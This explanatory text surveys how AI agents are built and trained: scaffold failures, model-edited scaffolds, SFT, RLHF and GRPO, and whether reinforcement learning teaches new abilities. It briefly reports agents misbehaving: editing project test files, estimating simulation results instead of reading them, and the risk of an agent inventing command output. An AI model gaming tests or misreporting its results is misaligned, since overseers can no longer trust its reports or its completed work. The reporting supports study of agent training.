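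A failing agent rarely stops early. In the experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, the median failed run used about twice as many tokens as the median successful one. Much of the waste depended on the scaffold and its tools. A model with 27 billion parameters finished the job with 17,416 input tokens under Tau, but it used 2.4 million and made 108 tool calls under Codex with the GitHub tools attached.

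Faulty tools can also make a model look less capable than it is. In one configuration the researchers tested, a set-up mistake sent the GitHub server a variable's name instead of the password stored in it, so the server refused every request. The run ended as an ordinary partial success with no recorded error, and the only clue was a remark in the agent's closing message. After the researchers corrected the password, the agent completed the job in all three repeat runs.

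Agents often stop too soon. One task in Agents' Last Exam was to turn a recording of orchestral music into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. The agent exported the music file, but the grader could not confirm the other two, and the run scored zero. In another task, the agent set up an engineering simulation correctly, then estimated some of the results instead of reading them from the finished simulation. Hermes has a partial defence against this in programming, where such checks are easier to do than for a musical score. If the agent has changed code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the code works, the scaffold sends it back to check.

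Better scaffolding wouldn't fix most of those failures, though. When Sun and colleagues classified the failed runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute this mainly to missing professional knowledge.

AutoGPT showed in 2023 that the loop works poorly when the model isn't reliable enough. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it that March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Users typed in a role and a list of goals, and the program called the model repeatedly, giving it access to web searches, files and a searchable store of earlier results. It became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks. Users soon found that it repeated searches, lost track of what it had finished and ran up bills while accomplishing little.

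AutoGPT had more parts than mini-SWE-agent does, including the memory and an instruction to criticize its own plans. At the time, the standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, and OpenAI had not yet introduced its format for calling tools. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people gave AutoGPT open-ended goals, such as starting a business, that no test could check. Still, a simpler loop now works well on long programming tasks, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

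### Scaffolds that models improve

Models can now help design scaffolds. The usual method is to run an agent on practice tasks, have a model read the failed trajectories and edit the scaffold, then run the tasks again and keep the edits that improve the results. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to eight programming languages and three models to find out what the edits contain.

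Each run began with a two-sentence system prompt, a command line and instructions for submitting. The editing model, which was always the same model that did the tasks, could change the prompts, add tools, write up to twelve short lessons for later tasks, and add hooks, which are pieces of code that run at a chosen moment. For every edit, it had to name the failures it was addressing and predict which tasks would now succeed. Each language had 20 practice tasks and 50 separate test tasks, and the procedure ran for three rounds.

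In the C++ run with Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the starting scaffold solved 10 percent of the practice tasks. In 16 of the 18 failures, the agent had added its own tests to the project's test files. When the grader tried to install its hidden tests in the same files, the changes conflicted and no tests ran. The editing model added a rule against changing test files, and the score rose to 62.5 percent. The editing model then wrote a hook that reminds the agent to run the failing test before submitting, which raised the score to 72.5 percent. A third edit didn't help, so the procedure discarded it.

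The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three attempts, for three of the eight languages.

| Model | Language | Starting scaffold | mini-SWE-agent | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | C++ | 12.9 | 61.9 | 87.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Go | 13.0 | 25.9 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Python | 75.0 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | C++ | 34.3 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
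| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Go | 18.5 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Python | 73.2 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | C++ | 22.9 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Go | 22.2 | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Python | 67.9 | 65.5 | 67.9 |

In the full results, the evolved scaffold matched or beat mini-SWE-agent in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and language, although the paper's text gives the number as 14. Results in Python didn't improve with any model, and GPT-5-mini's results barely improved in any language. Yang and colleagues say this is because the procedure removes careless errors that a simple rule can prevent, and these were rare in Python and in GPT-5-mini's work. The remaining errors were failures to find the bug or to write a correct repair.

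The largest gains are less impressive than they look. Of the 256 test tasks that the evolved scaffolds recovered, 81 percent were ones where the agent had originally edited a test file. Editing a test file fails the task only because of how this benchmark grades repairs, and a programmer might welcome the extra tests. The model could often already fix the bug in those tasks, and the scaffold change kept it from losing credit. The predictions were also a looser check on scaffold changes than the design suggests. After the rule about test files was added, the procedure recorded one predicted success and four misses, but still marked the change as confirmed because the overall score had risen.

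Yang and colleagues also tested whether the procedure could learn something other than common advice. They altered the environment so that running the tests failed with an error message that included the fix. The editing model never recorded the fix but added its usual advice about checking work, and scores fell slightly.

It rarely wrote new tools either, and when the researchers supplied one for finding duplicated code, the evolved scaffold did worse with it than without it. By contrast, Barbaste and colleagues report that a similar system, Agentic Harness Engineering, started from a bare command line and reached 71.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and that its gains came from tools, memory and intervening code, while changes to the system prompt alone didn't help. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear which parts of a scaffold are most worth improving.

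The editing doesn't seem to need a strong model. Yang and colleagues tried three editors for Go tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the score from 18.5 to 35.6 percent, and an open-weight model with only 20 billion parameters raised it to 34.2 percent. Each attempt at a task had a spending limit of $1.50, so running all 20 practice tasks once cost at most $30.

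## How fine-tuning makes a model a dependable agent

Unlike a prompt or a scaffold, post-training changes the model's parameters. It explains why the tuned version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves about four-fifths of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, while the base version solved none when given only the task descriptions.

Developers combine three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards outputs that people rate highly. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the model when an automatic check shows that it has completed a task.

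### Imitating answers and trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. For a chat model, each text is an instruction followed by a good answer. For an agent, it is a trajectory, such as the web-shop repair from the user's request to the passing test. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

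where $x$ is the opening prompt and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the text that follows. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for all others.

Tool results get a mask of 0, so the model isn't trained to predict them, but they stay in its context when it predicts the next command. In the web-shop trajectory, the reasoning and the commands count towards the loss, but the line reporting a total of 100 instead of 90 doesn't. Training on that line would teach the model to write test results itself, and an agent that invents a command's output instead of waiting for it is dangerous to rely on.

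A mask can also cover mistakes. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes keeping faulty steps in the trajectories but leaving them out of the loss. If the recorded agent edits the wrong file, sees the test fail and undoes the edit, the model learns to undo a bad edit without learning to make one.

Writing trajectories by hand is tedious, so developers usually have a strong model attempt many tasks and keep the attempts that succeed. A model trained on these attempts writes valid commands and reruns tests without needing examples in its prompt. But imitation has two weaknesses. Training weights every unmasked token equally, whether it belongs to the decisive edit or to a passing remark. The examples also come from a better agent, so they rarely show the kinds of trouble the trained model will get into on its own.

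Some of this imitation now happens before post-training begins. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports adding agent data during mid-training, the late part of pretraining. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on about 10 million pairs of bug reports and code changes, roughly 160 billion tokens, and gave synthetic agent trajectories extra weight towards the end. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on far more agent-like text than any fine-tuning set contains.

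### Rewarding what people prefer

For many requests there is no single correct answer to imitate, but people can easily say which of two answers they prefer. In RLHF, developers collect such comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r(x, y)$ that agrees with them. The language model then writes its own answers, and training adjusts its parameters to maximize

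$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalizes drifting away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one of two answers to the same question scores half a point higher, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148. With $\beta = 1$, it multiplies them by only about 1.6.

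The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like. It learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable for answers very different from those. Without a penalty, training can produce text that scores well but that nobody would want. Zhipu's report describes this as a known fault of such reward models, and Zhipu combines them with fixed rules and with language models that write out an evaluation. Zhipu also mixes in answers written by human experts, because training only on model-written text made the style wordy and formulaic.

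RLHF gives a chat model much of its manner, including much of its readiness to refuse, but it does less for an agent. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* that standard RLHF treats each response as a separate case. Someone comparing two closing messages about the web shop will prefer the clearer one, but can't tell from either whether the test now passes.

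Developers also rely less on human ratings than they used to. DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model for its V4 series. For tasks without an automatic check, the model being trained itself scores trajectories against written criteria, and training also improves its scoring. DeepSeek reports needing only a small set of human annotations for this.

### Rewarding finished tasks

Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs tasks, a place to attempt them and a way to check the result, but it doesn't need example solutions. For the web shop, the task is to resolve the user's complaint, the place is a sandbox (an isolated copy of the project where commands can't do harm), and the check is a set of tests that the model can't change. The model works through the whole task in its scaffold and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't.

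A reward means little until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from DeepSeek that many developers have adopted, compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

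Suppose the model tries the web-shop repair eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$, so the two successes have the same total weight as the six failures.

Every token that the model wrote in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more likely and those of the six failed attempts less likely, again leaving out the tool results. To keep one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO maximizes

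$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\bigl(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens counted in attempt $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a successful attempt stops earning anything extra once its probability has risen by 20 percent.

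This is a crude way to assign credit. In one of the six failures, the model may have found the right function and then mistyped the correction, and the good steps get the same −0.58 as the typo. In one of the successes, it may have opened five irrelevant files first, and training reinforces that too. Over thousands of groups, helpful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so the errors tend to cancel out.

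If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight 92 percent of the time, so most of the computation is wasted. With groups of 32, the size Zhipu used when training GLM-5 on reasoning problems, the same model would still fail every attempt 72 percent of the time.

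The starting model must therefore already succeed sometimes. The base models that solved nothing on SWE-bench with a bare task description would give the method almost no successes to learn from under the same conditions. DeepSeek fine-tunes on examples before it starts reinforcement learning, and other developers choose tasks to match the model's ability. *SWE-Universe* (2026) first ran the starting model on its coding tasks and removed those that were too hard or too easy. Reinforcement learning then raised a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from about 32 to 42 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

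Developers vary the details of the formula. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the coding model of Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because its rewards also cover things like coding style and the length of the work. If eight attempts all succeed, but four earn 1.00 and four earn 0.99 because of their length, dividing by the tiny standard deviation would give them advantages of +1 and −1, and the model would learn as much from that small difference in reward as from a real failure.

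Developers no longer always use the penalty for drift at this stage. Cursor keeps one, but Zhipu removed it from GLM-5's training on reasoning problems so that the model would improve faster. Without the penalty, nothing in the formula itself preserves what the model learned earlier, such as a habit of refusing.

### Whether 78 examples are enough

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) claimed in *LIMI* that a model needs very few examples to become a capable agent. Their training set had 78 trajectories. Sixty of the tasks came from working developers and researchers, and the team generated the other 18 from GitHub code changes with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. Four doctoral students worked through all 78 tasks with GPT-5 as the agent, repeating each one until it succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest was 152,000.

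Fine-tuning on this set raised the score of GLM-4.5, an earlier Zhipu model with 355 billion parameters, from 45.1 to 73.5 percent on AgencyBench, a test of long software and research projects. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 separately on larger public collections. Training on 10,000 coding examples raised its score to 47.8 percent, but training on 7,610 web-browsing examples lowered it to 36.7, and training on 260 trajectories published by Zhipu lowered it to 29.2. The model trained on the smaller set scored 25.7 percentage points higher than the one trained on 10,000 examples, a relative improvement of 53.7 percent. In one place, the paper mistakenly gives the 53.7 figure as percentage points.

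GLM-4.5 was already an agent. Xiao and colleagues mention that it was built for agent tasks and made successful tool calls 90.6 percent of the time. According to Zhipu's later report, for GLM-5 the company greatly expanded the agent and coding data it had used in GLM-4.5's supervised fine-tuning, and it continued to train on bug reports together with the code that fixed them. The 78 trajectories added about 3.3 million tokens to GLM-4.5's earlier training. Xiao and colleagues did not fine-tune a base model on them.

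The benchmark also has close ties to *LIMI*. Xiao and colleagues used a version with ten multi-stage tasks. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) published a larger version with 138 tasks in *AgencyBench*, and nine of the fourteen people who wrote that paper had also worked on *LIMI*. One of the original ten tasks is to build a web version of the board game Gomoku in stages, up to a strong computer opponent. *LIMI* prints a five-stage request to build exactly that as an example of the rich queries behind its demonstrations. If that request was among the 78 used for training, the model was trained on one of the tasks it was tested on.

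The effect is much smaller on other people's benchmarks. The paper reports an average rise from 43.0 to 57.2 percent, but that average includes AgencyBench. The other seven scores, which cover customer service, coding and scientific computing, rise from an average of 42.1 to 45.6 percent. Without the command-line scaffold, their average rises from 48.7 to about 50 percent.

Those last figures also show that GLM-4.5 scored more than six points lower inside the scaffold than outside it. Xiao and colleagues had collected all their trajectories in that scaffold, so the model trained on them probably learned, in part, how to work in it. The larger datasets came from other set-ups and other teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples. A fairer test would have used 780 trajectories collected in the same way.

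*LIMI* is good evidence that a few dozen well-made trajectories can fit an existing agent to a new scaffold and to longer projects. This is useful because almost any well-funded team could produce 78 trajectories. It doesn't show that agency itself needs few examples, and *Agent-World* (2026) is evidence against this for training in interactive environments. As the number of environments grew from zero to about 2,000, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent. Most of the gain came from the first 500 environments, but scores were still rising slowly at about 2,000.

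### From occasional to regular success

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative small experiment in *OpenForge RL*. They started with a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which it uses for each token. Its developers had trained it to reason at length, but it was a poor agent. The tasks were everyday office work, such as reading email, searching a knowledge base or updating a helpdesk ticket.

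For supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, attempted each task three times, and 892 successful trajectories were kept. Reinforcement learning used 343 further tasks, each with a program to check the result. The test was ClawEval, a benchmark of similar tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Training | Succeeded in all three attempts | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded once or twice | Never succeeded |
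|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 14.3 | 39.8 | 25.5 | 60.2 |
| 892 trajectories | 21.7 | 52.1 | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| 892 trajectories, then 343 tasks | 31.7 | 55.9 | 24.2 | 44.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly increased the range of tasks the model could do. The share of tasks it solved at least once rose by 12.3 points, and the share it solved every time rose by 7.4. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model more consistent, adding 3.8 points to the first share and 10 to the second. One would expect this because, with the group-based update, the model learns from tasks it solves only some of the time.

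The average success rate on a single attempt, which rose from 26.1 to 36.2 and then to 45.1 percent, does not show this. If every task had a 45.1 percent chance of success, the final model would solve only 9 percent of tasks in all three attempts and 83 percent in at least one. The real figures are much closer together, which means that the model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others. An office could hand over the tasks it nearly always succeeds at with some confidence, if it knew which ones they were.

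Reinforcement learning changed how the model worked as well as how often it succeeded. In one scaffold, general shell commands fell from 22.6 to 13.9 percent of its tool calls, and it more often used the tool designed for the task. In another scaffold, it more often read back what it had just written, for instance by listing the tickets after creating one, and more often used every service a task required.

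Reinforcement learning improved recovery from errors, but recovery remained the weakest of the abilities that Yu, Peng and colleagues tracked. They measured it as the share of attempts that still succeed after at least one failed command, and they suspect that it needs its own training data. Training examples with masked mistakes, like Zhipu's, are one way to supply that data, since they show the model a recovery without teaching it the error. Weak recovery matters most in long tasks, where uncorrected errors compound.

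The improvement is also partly due to a low starting point. Qwen3-Coder, a related model of the same size that its developers had tuned for programming, had none of this training, yet on ClawEval it scored 30.4 percent on all three attempts and 49.7 percent on at least one. The newly trained model did little more than match this on ClawEval, and anyone could already download Qwen3-Coder. On two other benchmarks of tool use, the newly trained model scored about nine points higher than Qwen3-Coder.

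The work was cheap by the standards of the field. Reinforcement learning took 100 updates, each with eight attempts at each of eight tasks, and ran for 48 hours on eight Nvidia B200 processors. A pipeline of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and the programs that check them, at an average of $4.36 and 16 minutes per task, or about $1,500 for all 343 tasks. That total excludes the human work of designing the pipeline and the training software, but anyone repeating the experiment can now start from the published code.

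### Training inside the scaffold

A model trained in a scaffold learns the scaffold's tool names and call format, what an error looks like, and how much of the history it can expect to see. In an unfamiliar scaffold, the model has to work these out from the prompt, and it scores lower.

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that *Kimi K2.5* (2026) already describes as agentic. Kimi's developers reported a score of 73.0 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, but the same model scored 65.1 percent in Cursor's scaffold. After Cursor trained it further on code and then with reinforcement learning, it scored 73.7 percent in that scaffold. If the two test set-ups were otherwise alike, nearly all of that improvement made up for what the model had lost by changing scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 61.7 percent, above both the 47.3 percent that Kimi K2.5 scored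 in Cursor's tests and the 50.8 percent that its developers reported.

The gain was largest on Cursor's own benchmark, where the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent. Cursor built the benchmark from its engineers' real coding sessions, so models that suit Cursor's users and tools score higher. The score is therefore a poor predictor of how Composer 2 would perform elsewhere, but this matters less to Cursor's customers because they will use the model in Cursor.

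To train the model this way, Cursor ran a copy of its production servers alongside the training, so that each practice task used the same tools as the product. It deliberately changed a few things, such as rejecting sloppy tool calls more strictly. The training also covers compaction, because the final reward applies to both the model's actions and its summaries of its work. A summary that drops a needed fact tends to end in failure, so the model learns to write fewer such summaries. Cursor found that training compaction this way led to fewer errors than using a separate prompt for summarizing, with far fewer tokens.

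Training on whole tasks can also produce unintended habits. Composer 2 began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal. Cursor watched for such changes and added rewards to counter them.

What a model learns in one scaffold carries over only partly to others. In the *OpenForge RL* experiments, training only in a light scaffold called ZeroClaw raised a model's single-attempt score there from 32.5 to 46.0 percent, but in OpenAI's Codex only from 12.2 to 16.8 percent. Training that also included Codex and a third scaffold, OpenClaw, raised the score to 32.5 percent in Codex and 48.5 percent in ZeroClaw. Training in several scaffolds did not lower the score in any of them. The test put Codex and OpenClaw at a disadvantage, because in them the model had to reach the benchmark's tools through written instructions and a command line. *KAT-Coder-V2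 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, lists generalization across scaffolds among the aims of the model's reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's report contains a similar warning. In tasks with tools, its V4 models keep all their earlier reasoning in the context. They may lose this benefit in scaffolds that pass tool results to the model as if a user had typed them. DeepSeek recommends switching off the reasoning mode in such scaffolds.

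Researchers have started to train the model and change the scaffold in the same run. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) presents a system that adjusts a coding agent's tools and hooks as reinforcement learning changes the model. When the researchers removed the new tools and hooks but kept the final parameters, the success rate on single attempts fell by up to 7.7 points, so that part of the improvement depended on using the trained model with the new scaffold. An earlier method, which the paper calls Co-Harness, alternates between improving the scaffold and fine-tuning the model on trajectories that the improved scaffold produces.

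### The scale of training at leading developers

The small experiments start from models that large companies have already spent a great deal on. The companies' technical reports from 2026 give some idea of how much practice a leading agent gets, although the units differ between reports.

For GLM-5, Zhipu built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments with automatic checks, about 29 times the number of tasks in the *OpenForge RL* run, and added command-line and search tasks. DeepSeek and Cursor each run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster. Cursor can start more than 500 a second on each cluster, and it trained Composer 2 using GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Kuaishou reports running tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the report on Kimi K3, a later model in the Kimi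 series, describes reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes. By comparison, the whole *OpenForge RL* run for office tasks consisted of 6,400 attempts.

The counts of simultaneous sandboxes measure capacity, which developers also use for work other than training. DeepSeek evaluates its models in its sandboxes, and Cursor runs part of its product on the same system it uses for training. The counts also don't show how many distinct tasks are running, because a group-based update needs several sandboxes for each task.

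Large developers also divide the training. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each first on examples and then with GRPO. It then merges more than ten of them into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the merged model writes its own trajectories and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives to each next token. Unlike ordinary imitation, this method corrects the model in the situations it actually reaches. It also gives feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end. Zhipu uses a similar step to restore skills that later rounds of training had eroded.

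Training a model on one kind of task seems to help it with others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. A developer can therefore put most of its training effort into coding, where tests are easy to run, and still get an agent that is better at work that is hard to check.

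After its two days of reinforcement learning, the small model still solved only 31.7 percent of ClawEval tasks in all three attempts, compared with 47.2 percent for its teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, and 70.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Both of those models were much stronger to begin with, so agent training alone doesn't explain the difference.

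## Whether fine-tuning brings out abilities or teaches them

Suppose two language models fail at the web-shop repair every time. One reads and corrects code well but writes its commands in a format that the scaffold rejects. The other has never seen the programming language the shop uses. A few dozen example trajectories might fix the first model's formatting, and a hobbyist could do the training in an evening. Teaching the second model the language would take far more text and computing power. A test before training would not reveal this difference, because both models would score zero.

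*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this difference matters for safety. If a dangerous ability is already latent in a model, people with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. Teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more of both, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

Many researchers think post-training mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Lin and colleagues' comparison supports this view, since the tuned chat model's next token was the base model's first choice more than three-quarters of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also supports it, because it can only reinforce successes the model already produces. The opposing view is that language models might discover methods their training text doesn't contain, since programs that learned Go from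 scratch by reinforcement learning found strategies that beat the best human players.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the analogy with Go. There are so many more possible texts than possible moves in Go that a language model trained from scratch would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, whose habits make sensible attempts likely. But those habits also keep the model from trying anything very different, and when it does, the result is usually nonsense that earns no reward.

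### Success over many attempts

Researchers usually test the two views with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has about a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but if it were tested only once, it would nearly always fail and appear to lack the ability.

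Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 successes in 128 attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@64 is about 75 percent. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

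Training can improve a model's pass@$k$ at small $k$ and lower it at large $k$. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a benchmark per attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 60 percent chance on half of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2 to 30 percent, but pass@64 falls from 73 to 50 percent. The training made the model far more useful but halved the number of problems it can solve at all. If training had mainly taught the model to solve new problems, the trained model should still beat the base model at large $k$.

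### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues found that the advantage usually disappears. They took base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and compared them with versions trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, giving both the same prompt without worked examples. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

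The researchers also trained a model themselves, using GRPO on a Qwen2.5 base model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
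| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After the first 150 steps, the model kept improving on the problems it had practised but gained only about three more points on new ones. The share of problems it could solve at all fell slowly throughout.

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote, but they checked this on only two problems.

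By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities when training adds them, so the lack of improvement after reinforcement learning is stronger evidence that it added none.

The paper's claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is too strong. Yue and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with six reinforcement learning algorithms. Given 256 attempts at each problem, three of the six trained versions solved slightly more new problems than the base model, and all six solved slightly more on an easier test, MATH500. The differences were at most 1.2 points, so the results support "little or no expansion" of the model's abilities better than a general loss.

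In this experiment, training also left much of the base model's ability unused. The base model solved 69.1 percent of the new problems within 256 attempts, but the best of the six trained versions solved only 28.1 percent on the first attempt. A better training method might close much of that gap without teaching the model anything new.

### Replies to the finding

The paper by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and its finding drew several replies. One was that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times at each problem would get about 64 percent of them right at least once.

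In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. An eight-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The advantage was much less clear on MATH500 and another easier problem set, where the base model needed only a few attempts to find a sound solution. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

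Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, six had solutions clear enough to judge, and five of these had at least one sound solution. For the trained model, the figure was four out of six. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the whole result.

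Wen and colleagues also show why training that checks only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $q$ of the model's attempts are sound and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO gives sound and unsound attempts average advantages of

$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

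With $q = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This fits the extraction view quite well, because training can have this effect only if $q$ starts above zero.

Another reply is that mathematics is the wrong place to look, because pretraining text contains so many worked problems that there may be few useful methods left to discover. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) recounts that the ProRL project trained a model for unusually long and argued that it could then solve some problems the base model had failed in extensive sampling. The examples included puzzles about shapes made of letters, on which the base model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used synthetic puzzles designed to require new strategies, and the model reached a 100 percent success rate on one family of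 them after reinforcement learning in stages. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something new, but a single family of artificial puzzles can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that plain reinforcement learning mostly fails to extend what a model can solve, and try to fix this. Their method targets the hardest problems, where the model learns nothing from GRPO because every attempt fails. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the ones the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, ran GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times.

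Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, plain GRPO lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. Before training, the models had failed a combined 538 test problems in 256 attempts each. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before.

The starting scores look suspiciously low, though. One of the five models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but it solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 on the first attempt. An untuned Qwen2.5 model scored 17.7 percent in the same experiment but 34.5 percent when Yue and colleagues tested it. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on the length of answers, may have held the models back. If so, part of the gain came from learning to work within that set-up.

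### Tool use and the number of rounds

In all these experiments, the model answers without taking any actions. An agent can gather information while it works, and extra attempts don't always make up for missing information. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. If it can search only once per attempt, it has to guess the rest, however many attempts it gets. Similarly, an agent limited to one command in the web shop can't read the error message and then open the function named in it.

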